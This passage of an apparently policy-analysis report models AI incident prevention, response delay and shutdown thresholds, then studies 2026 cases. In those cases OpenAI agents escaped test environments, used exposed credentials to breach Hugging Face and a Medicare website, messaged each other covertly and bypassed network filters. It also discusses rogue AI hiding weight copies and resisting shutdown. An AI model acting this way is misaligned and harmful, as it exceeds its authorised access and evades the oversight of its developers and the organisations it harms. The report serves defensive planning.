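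A team that responds to several hazards may also be busy when an AI incident begins. If other emergencies fully occupy it for a quarter of the year, its annual saving on the ordinary AI incident falls from $400 million to $300 million. The saving would be even lower if attackers waited for a storm to strike. Generators have less of this problem because each one stays at its own hospital. Planners should therefore be more careful about counting the same engineers toward several hazards than about counting the same equipment that way.

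A single prevention measure can also reduce several risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many different malicious attacks, and that general safety norms reduce both accidents and risks that nobody has yet identified. Other measures, such as research on deflecting asteroids, address only one hazard. An AI developer that filters out one known type of malicious instruction is also addressing mainly one hazard, while a developer that limits what its agents can access guards against misunderstandings, hidden instructions and takeovers.

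Formal theory gives planners limited help when they face several hazards at once. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, remark that only a few papers had studied self-protection in the presence of other risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide money between risks, but they note that extending their analysis to do so would be straightforward for someone who knew how spending changes each probability.

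### Losses that nobody can reverse

Using an annual expected loss assumes that a catastrophe is a large financial loss after which the country carries on as usual. That is reasonable for the $10 billion incident, which can recur, but not for extinction or a permanent loss of control, which can happen only once and leave no later period over which good and bad years could average out.

For an irreversible event, it makes more sense to look at the probability of avoiding it over a long period. At 0.2 per cent a year, the catastrophe has about a 9.5 per cent chance of happening within fifty years. The prevention programme lowers the annual figure to 0.14 per cent and the fifty-year figure to about 6.8 per cent, if the government keeps paying for it. A programme that merely delayed the catastrophe by a few years would lower the fifty-year figure by much less, even if it looked just as good in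 its first year.

The dollar loss assigned to the catastrophe is also open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If a planner accepts that and raises the loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, prevention saves about $60 billion a year and the ordinary incident hardly affects the ranking. The result then depends almost entirely on a moral judgement and a very uncertain probability, so the planner should state both, not just the total.

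The one-year formula leaves out the value of learning from reversible incidents. A government that contains an incident can find out what caused it and make the next one less likely, so response today may lower p in later years. After an irreversible catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn, or the survivors may have no power to change anything.

Measures that limit harm can sometimes make an otherwise permanent loss reversible. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, an offline copy limits the harm to a few days of disruption. Without a copy, some of that information would be lost permanently.

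## How delay limits monitoring, shutdown and response

In the worked example, the response programme was assumed to remove 40 per cent of the harm from an ordinary AI incident. How much a real programme can remove depends largely on its response delay, because responders cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Response delay is the time from the top event until harm stops growing, and it includes the time taken to detect the event, decide what to do and act.

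Suppose a coding agent begins deleting a company's customer records at midnight. An engineer notices at 8 a.m., the manager authorized to take the service offline agrees to do so at 10, and the agent loses its access at 10:30, ten and a half hours after the deletions began. A faster off switch would shorten that delay by at most half an hour. An automatic alarm could shorten it by up to eight hours, but only if someone with that authority is awake to hear it.

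### Detecting, deciding and acting

Monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect an incident. Somani, Friedman and colleagues note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators. They add that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A monitor that does well in tests may therefore miss the first signs of an incident in a hospital or a bank.

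Agreeing in advance who has the authority to act shortens the decision. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might have to argue about that while the harm grows. Several "kill switch" bills are before the US Congress. One would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. But Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is still unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

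In November 2026 the California governor's administration proposed letting state officials order a company to shut down an AI model in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it. The shutdown would therefore not have to wait for the court's decision, though officials would still need time to gather the evidence. The proposal is not binding, and California has no such power today.

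Shutdown mechanisms reduce the time it takes to act. According to Tech Policy Press (2024), a developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone can query the model, disable a feature, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. With agents, stopping the software may not stop its effects. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, which may still carry it out. It also reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut an agent's network access and its link to the machines running its model.

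Refineries and chemical plants combine monitoring, shutdown and response in systems that halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions, as *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains. An AI developer can copy this arrangement only if it can define the hazardous condition beforehand, which is easier for a pressure limit than for an agent misreading a request. The shutdown mechanism also has to work when it is needed. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the California plan calls for independent bodies to test shutdown procedures regularly, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

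Cutting an hour from the response delay has the same benefit whether the hour is saved in detecting, deciding or acting. A planner should therefore look for the cheapest way to save an hour, which may well be giving the night shift signed instructions.

### How fast the harm grows

The value of that hour depends on the incident. In a simple model, harm starts at h, doubles every d hours and stops at a ceiling C, when the agent has no more records to delete or systems to enter. After a response delay of T hours, the harm is

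h × 2^(T/d), or C if that is smaller.

For illustration, the table below uses a starting harm of $10,000 and a ceiling of about $10.5 billion. The ceiling is twenty doublings above the starting harm and close to the $10 billion incident in the worked example.

| Response delay | Harm if it doubles every 6 hours | Harm if it doubles every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
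| 48 hours | $2.6 million | $10.5 billion |
| 24 hours | $160,000 | $10.5 billion |
| 9 hours | $28,000 | $2.6 billion |
| 5 hours | $18,000 | $10 million |
| 1 hour | $11,000 | $40,000 |

In the slow incident, cutting the delay from 48 to 24 hours removes four doublings, so the harm falls sixteenfold. In the fast incident, harm reaches its ceiling after 10 hours, so cutting the delay from 48 hours to 24, or even to 12, prevents no harm. Cutting it below 10 hours would reduce the harm sharply. A delay of 9 hours leaves a quarter of the harm, and a delay of 5 hours leaves about a thousandth.

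In the slow incident, shortening the delay from 48 to 24 hours cuts the harm sixteenfold but saves only $2.4 million. Shortening it from 120 to 96 hours gives the same sixteenfold cut but saves almost $10 billion, because the harm at 120 hours is close to its ceiling.

Below the ceiling, each d hours cut from the delay halves the harm. A planner can therefore apply the halving rule of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues by comparing the cost of responding six hours sooner with the cost of halving the probability of the incident. If the fast incident is the main worry and the present delay is two days, cutting the first 38 hours does not reduce the harm. A modest budget would then do more good in prevention, unless an automatic mechanism can bring the delay below 10 hours in one step.

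Planners who do not know the doubling time d should not base their estimates on its average. If the slow and fast incidents are equally likely, the average is 3.25 hours, and at that rate cutting the delay from 48 to 24 hours would appear to save $277 million. The true expected saving is $1.2 million, half of what the cut saves in the slow incident.

Response programmes can also slow the growth of harm or lower its ceiling. A limit on how often users can query a model might stretch the doubling time from 30 minutes to an hour, so harm would take 20 hours to reach its ceiling instead of 10. Offline backups and barriers between parts of a network lower the ceiling, so they help even if nobody notices the incident for a week.

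The doubling model fits best where the cause of harm multiplies, as when an agent copies itself or each compromised system gives access to others. An agent that deletes records at a constant speed, by contrast, does twice as much damage in twice the time, so halving the delay halves the harm. A leaked secret does most of its damage at once. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats how hard a harm is to interrupt as separate from how severe it is. It calls for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, because some AI incidents may escalate rapidly.

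### When an uncertain alarm justifies a shutdown

Responders rarely know at first whether an alarm is real. If they wait for proof, they lengthen the delay, and if they act on every alarm, they repeatedly interrupt services that people need. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of a false shutdown, and A the harm that a shutdown averts if the alarm is real, minus the shutdown's own cost. On average, shutting down gains q × A and loses (1 − q) × F. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which means when

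q > F / (A + F).

If a false shutdown costs $50 million and a justified one saves a net $950 million, responders should shut the system down when the probability that the shutdown is justified is at least 50 / 1,000, or 5 per cent, even though they expect to be wrong in up to 19 cases out of 20. At that threshold, 20 alarms would lead to 19 false shutdowns costing $950 million in total and one justified shutdown saving the same amount.

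Collateral damage raises the threshold because it adds to the cost of a false shutdown and reduces the net benefit of a justified one. If a shutdown costs S whether or not the alarm is real, and averts harm of G (before subtracting S) when it is real, the threshold is S / G. In the example, S is $50 million and G is $1 billion, so the threshold is 5 per cent. If many hospitals and payment firms come to depend on the model and a shutdown now costs $300 million, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If those users have a second supplier or a manual procedure that reduces the cost to $20 million, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

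Resilience shortens the decision to shut down a model, because responders can act on weaker evidence when a mistaken shutdown would do less harm. ITPro reports that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single frontier model and so have more to lose from a shutdown. A fund that helped them keep a fallback would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown and let officials act sooner in a real incident.

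Milder measures have lower thresholds. If blocking one customer costs $10,000 and would avert $10 million in losses, a suspicion of 0.1 per cent is enough to justify it. The California proposal would reduce S in two ways. According to UA.News, it would limit officials to the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and require them to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

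More accurate monitoring also speeds up the decision to shut down. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 installations of an agent, and ten of them go seriously wrong in a year. The monitor catches nine, but also raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the others, or about 500. Less than 2 per cent of alarms are real, which is below the 5 per cent threshold for shutting down immediately, so staff have to investigate first. If the developer reduces the false alarm rate to 1 per cent and the monitor still catches nine, about 8 per cent of alarms are real and staff can shut down at once.

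The formula compares acting now with never acting. If the staff could find out in an hour whether the alarm is real, they should weigh the cost of a needless shutdown against the harm that an hour's delay would add. With q at 10 per cent and S at $50 million, waiting saves an expected $45 million, so it is the better choice if a real incident would do less than $450 million of extra harm in that hour. In the fast incident in the table, this is true for about the first seven hours. After that, the staff should shut down without waiting, unless the harm has already reached its ceiling, when a shutdown would cost money without averting any harm.

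### Escalation criteria agreed in advance

Nobody in an emergency can calculate q and G with confidence, so organisations write simpler criteria beforehand. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international action. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (countries must coordinate), alert (countries should share information or offer support) or discard.

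The assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether any legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. The incident then goes straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the system. Otherwise, the assessor asks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country would affect others, and whether a near miss has revealed a flaw that exists elsewhere.

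Triggers that need no confirmed harm can save the most time. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next, so waiting for confirmed harm delays the response by the whole time between the help and the attack. Gomez and colleagues would use such triggers where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. In the shutdown formula, these cases have a very large G and leave little time to investigate. The World Health Organization similarly requires governments to report smallpox from the first case. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 mostly require harm to occur first. Under the California law, for instance, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

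The criteria led to five escalations, two alerts and three discards when tested on ten incidents and variants of them. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code triggered escalation immediately. The criteria were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small events. Users of the Grok image generator made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and an assessor who took each image separately might have rated it as moderate. The severity criterion applied only when the assessor grouped the images by their common cause. The detection time for this kind of harm therefore includes the time it takes to recognise that separate complaints are related.

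Some harm has no top event from which to measure a delay. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. It has no clear beginning, so a trigger based on the presence of harm would fire either constantly or never. They suggest an approach used by banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first need to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously, which they do not yet do.

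Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on only ten incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The criteria also leave out detection time, which they consider a property of the monitoring system rather than of the incident. The criteria can therefore shorten the decision only after somebody has noticed a problem. Developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them. Even full access to developers' data would not always help, because intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered one Russian influence campaign in the sample without that data.

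Reporting deadlines also have to match the speed of the harm. Al Bayan reports that the California plan would cut the deadline for dangerous safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the table's slow incident, a report after 48 hours would leave time to prevent nearly all of the harm, but one after 15 days would arrive long after the harm had reached its ceiling. In the fast incident, both reports would arrive too late.

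### Matching containment to the incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a scheme for managing loss of control, which policy writers define as a situation where regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. Under this scheme, governments need containment and recovery plans for the extremely costly cases. A response plan is useless if regaining control would be impossible, so the only worthwhile work is to change conditions beforehand so that the same scenario would be extremely costly instead.

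In Gruetzemacher's examples, robots would stop operating unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power systems would keep a physical off switch that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people to be present. Even a very capable AI system could not get around these measures by persuasion or computation, because they rely on physical and mathematical limits.

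Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, for example, many agents might interact too quickly for people to intervene, or compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply, without any system trying to escape human authority. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control and adapts to how people respond.

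Circuit-breakers suit accidental incidents because they act automatically and are easy to reset. The harm in these incidents comes from systems that are too fast or too closely linked, so it tends to stop once something slows or separates them. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safety limit. For adversarial incidents, officials need graduated measures that they authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher takes the idea of this ladder of measures from nuclear strategy, but uses it to keep each step proportionate rather than to send signals to an opponent.

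Three classes of severity then determine how far the measures may go.

| Class | Restrictions on infrastructure | Circuit-breakers for accidental incidents | Graduated measures for adversarial incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
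| 1 | Substantial, mainly on data centres, networks and robots | Emergency shutdowns under regulatory powers, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing hardware, coordinated international action |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects, to avert an existential outcome |

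Circuit-breakers suit the lower classes best. Gruetzemacher warns that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at Class 2 because a false alarm would do too much damage. The possible exception Gruetzemacher allows is a trigger with an extreme threshold, in case people lose the ability to order a shutdown themselves. A compromised circuit-breaker should leave the system disconnected.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from threat neutralisation, which removes its cause before officials restore power or networks. Restoring them too early lets the incident resume at roughly its previous strength. For example, an adversarial system might have hidden copies of its weights on consumer devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end. The longer officials take to find such copies, the longer the shutdown lasts and the larger S becomes.

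Gruetzemacher suggests that officials adopt a class of containment when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would do. If the rule instead compares the harm containment would avert with the harm it would do, it is the same as the shutdown rule for an alarm that is certainly real. If officials are only 50 per cent sure, the harm averted has to be at least twice the harm containment would do. But officials will act too late if they count the damage already done instead of the damage still to come. In the fast incident, the harm passes $50 million after a little over six hours and reaches $10.5 billion less than four hours later.

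The ladder has a similar weakness against a fast adversary. Each step needs authorisation at a higher level, and if harm doubles every 30 minutes, it quadruples during an hour spent obtaining that authorisation. Officials must also work out whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before they can choose between the two kinds of measure, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the scheme. A planner could partly avoid both problems by letting automatic Class 0 measures trigger in either case, since they do little damage if they turn out to be the wrong kind.

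Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. This connects resilience to willingness to act, as in the formula. Gruetzemacher thinks food supply is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe.

### Last-resort and local shutdowns

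If an AI system had already spread around the world, officials might consider much more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might in theory carry out alone and quickly.

One option is to damage electronics on the ground with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer considers the pulse's effect on computing equipment highly uncertain, since buildings and ordinary protective design would shield much of the equipment. The pulse could cripple power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

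Another way to respond to a rogue AI system is to shut down the internet. This would disrupt financial systems, public safety, traffic control and much else. A complete shutdown is also unlikely to succeed, because the network has so many owners and alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

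The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. These tools would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and might also escape control. Limits that keep such a tool under human control could make it too weak to defeat the rogue system, though access to whole data centres might compensate. Gruetzemacher thinks these tools are more useful for neutralising a system that is already contained than for containing one, because they don't immediately cut off the infrastructure it depends on.

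If a measure works only with probability s, it averts an average of s × G, and the threshold becomes S / (s × G). If a shutdown with a 5 per cent threshold worked only one time in five, the alarm would have to be at least 25 per cent likely to be real to justify it. The global options have an enormous S and an uncertain chance of working, so a rational government would use them only when it was almost certain of a catastrophe and had no alternatives left. Vermeer concludes that these options are unlikely to be reliable, that planning with other countries beforehand could make better local and regional responses possible, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore paramount.

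Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. These would cause far less damage, but they also involve delays. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. If the company refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to locate the machines, and in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running using on-site backup power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Such proposals speed up the decision without reducing the time needed to carry it out.

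### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer suspend the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

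Releasing a model openly lengthens every part of the response delay. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies of the model, and users can easily disable any monitoring software that comes with it. No official or company has authority over all the copies. Tech Policy Press notes that the tools for blocking users or withdrawing an openly released model are minimal or non-existent.

The developer of an open model cannot switch off copies that others run, but whoever runs a copy can. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off as soon as something goes wrong, without asking the developer. The developer's lack of control matters when a criminal runs a copy on private hardware, or when researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a model that thousands of organisations have already installed. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone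 use it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends measures that take effect before release or continue to work in distributed copies of the model. It identifies safety training as the only measure that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends on whether that training survives when others train the model further. It often does not survive, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

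One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so by that measure the release added little risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and a developer that later finds the baseline too dangerous cannot lower it. Faster shutdown does not affect copies on private hardware, but stricter tests before release can make their misuse less likely, and offline backups and spare equipment can limit the damage if it happens.

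## What AI incidents and crisis exercises show about response

Several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and planners can use the published timelines to measure real response delays. Here, the top event is the moment an agent enters another organisation's internal systems without permission. Stopping an agent before that moment counts as prevention, even if the agent has already escaped from its test environment.

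### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped from the test environment through a flaw in an internal software server. They found Hugging Face users' passwords and keys exposed on the internet and used them to break into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories, all in an attempt to score better on the test.

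Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Dubach's online summary of Hugging Face's own timeline dates the end of their access to 13 July, when the company cut it off. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

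OpenAI's monitoring never detected the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July that agents were attacking its own infrastructure. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after it was attacked, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

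Hugging Face's response therefore limited the harm, while OpenAI's response began six days after the intrusion ended. The agents' aim also limited the harm. By 12 July they held credentials for production databases and the company's internal messaging system, which a criminal group could have used to do far more damage.

On 19 July OpenAI interrupted an attack in progress, but responders began stopping the tests only at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI has since set new targets for alerts from the software that reads its models' written reasoning. The software should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If OpenAI had met these targets on 19 July, the tests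 would have stopped by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents took the secrets.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several earlier chances to prevent the break-in.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on the software server and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the server to reach outside addresses |
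| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face three days later.

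The decision of 27 June looks poor under the shutdown rule, which compares the disruption from a shutdown with the harm it would avert. Pausing one research test would have left some computers idle and delayed a result, so even weak evidence of danger would have justified it. The staff had a working monitor and correctly identified the source of the activity, but they had no criterion for when to stop.

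The repair of 5 and 6 July failed for another reason. Responders closed the route the agents had used but did not address the agents' tendency to look for such routes. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The repair is a small example of what Gruetzemacher warns about, which is restoring systems before removing the cause of an incident.

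An incident that nobody stops can also make the next one more likely. The agents that escaped on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were still open, so the model may have learned the habit then. The agents that attacked OpenAI on 19 July used key material that others had left on the server.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs of agents testing Hugging Face's network as early as 13 May. He thinks that catching them then could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both judgements benefit from hindsight, since it is easier to find a signal in old logs when you know what it led to. The alert of 27 June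 is stronger evidence on whether an earlier alarm would have prevented the breach, because staff saw it at the time and had two weeks to act.

### The Medicare portal

The second case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the model broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

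OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent a weekend and two working days confirming the flaw, and took the website offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September. They rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

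The website went offline 89 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 55 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency, which then needed five days to take the website offline. Albanese criticised the use of a generic inbox, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted staff checked it only once a day. But reading the email sooner would have saved at most a day and a half, whereas sending it in August would have saved four weeks with almost no extra effort.

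None of these delays increased the harm done by the agent, which had finished its task in June. The website held aggregate statistics and no patient records, so the potential harm was small regardless of the response. The delays mattered because they left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Services Australia eventually closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems. These steps mainly served to prevent a second break-in.

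### How the delays compare

The table counts days from the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July and at the Medicare website on 18 June.

| Time from the break-in until | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI noticed suspicious activity | 8 days | 55 days |
| Investigators traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents | 9 days | 55 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 9 days | 84 days |
| The victim closed off access | about 2.5 days | 89 days |
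| The public learned of the break-in | 5 days | 98 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, while Services Australia learned of its breach from the developer. That difference explains most of the gap in the fourth row. It suggests that better monitoring at hospitals, ministries and other likely targets could shorten response delays more than faster reporting by developers, although two cases are weak evidence for a spending decision. In the fast incident modelled earlier, where harm doubles every 30 minutes and peaks after ten hours, every delay in the table would have been too long to prevent any harm. Only the five and a half hours at OpenAI on 19 July would have been short enough.

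Reports on incidents at other companies give fewer dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic found its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of the misconfigured tests, which Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Straits Times adds that Google's Gemini got into multiple systems by guessing login details, but doesn't give the dates needed to calculate a delay.

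Notification seems to have become faster since September. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The company credited new real-time monitoring of models in training. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had also told Australian legislators that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

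### Learning from incidents as prevention

The companies' responses continued after containment. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.

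OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments, tighter network restrictions and stronger access controls, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). These are all preventive. The company is also building a tool that would let staff halt a whole class of tests at once, which could serve as either prevention or response.

A pause in training prevents incidents only while it lasts, unless the developer uses the time to add safeguards. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added them, but outsiders have few ways to check.

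In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* places the delay a few days after the Australian breaches became public. The timing suggests that the incidents made OpenAI more cautious. But the company might have held the model back because of the test results alone, in which case testing would deserve the credit.

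Other organisations also gain from an investigation. OpenAI reported the flaws in the software server to its maker, JFrog, which released a corrected version for all its customers. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its old records.

A planner should therefore count two benefits from detecting and investigating incidents: the harm that responders stop and the later incidents that the lessons prevent. The second can be much larger. The ordinary incident in the worked example has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. If investigating a minor break-in cuts that chance to 9 per cent, it saves an expected $100 million a year, however little damage the break-in did. An investigation that cost $5 million would pay for itself within a year if it cut the chance by just 0.05 percentage points.

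This calculation should include only changes that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI notes that many of its methods for making models behave as intended were in development well before the incident. An investigation can also produce a fix that doesn't last. OpenAI rebuilt a server in early July, and that fix lasted less than two days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much access outside investigators have had so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. A fuller search for root causes would require much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves,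 read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

### Incidents missing from the record

Almost all the information in these timelines comes from the companies whose agents did the damage. Even the independent investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose and that excludes the probing Wiedermann-Moeller found in May (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The Straits Times reports that outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to further incidents, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on the software package site RubyGems. OpenAI acknowledged some of these only after others had made them public.

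Measured delays understate the real ones because an incident enters the record only when somebody discovers it. The longest delays, those still running, are therefore missing. The Medicare breach would be missing too if OpenAI had not reviewed its old tests. Kwon told the Australian legislators that the company was still working through tests going back to November 2025, and each new discovery would add a case with a delay of many months.

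The incidents provide even less evidence about prevention. When a test environment contains an agent, nobody writes a report. Planners can count the break-ins but not the failed attempts, so they cannot calculate how often prevention works. They also cannot use these cases to test the worked example's assumption that a response programme removes 40 per cent of the harm, because nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone at Hugging Face without a response.

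The harm was also modest, since no one died and no essential service failed. The agents were not trying to hide from pursuers or survive a shutdown, and a team that can contain such agents in two and a half days may do much worse against an AI system that deliberately resists. For incidents that severe, planners have evidence only from exercises.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

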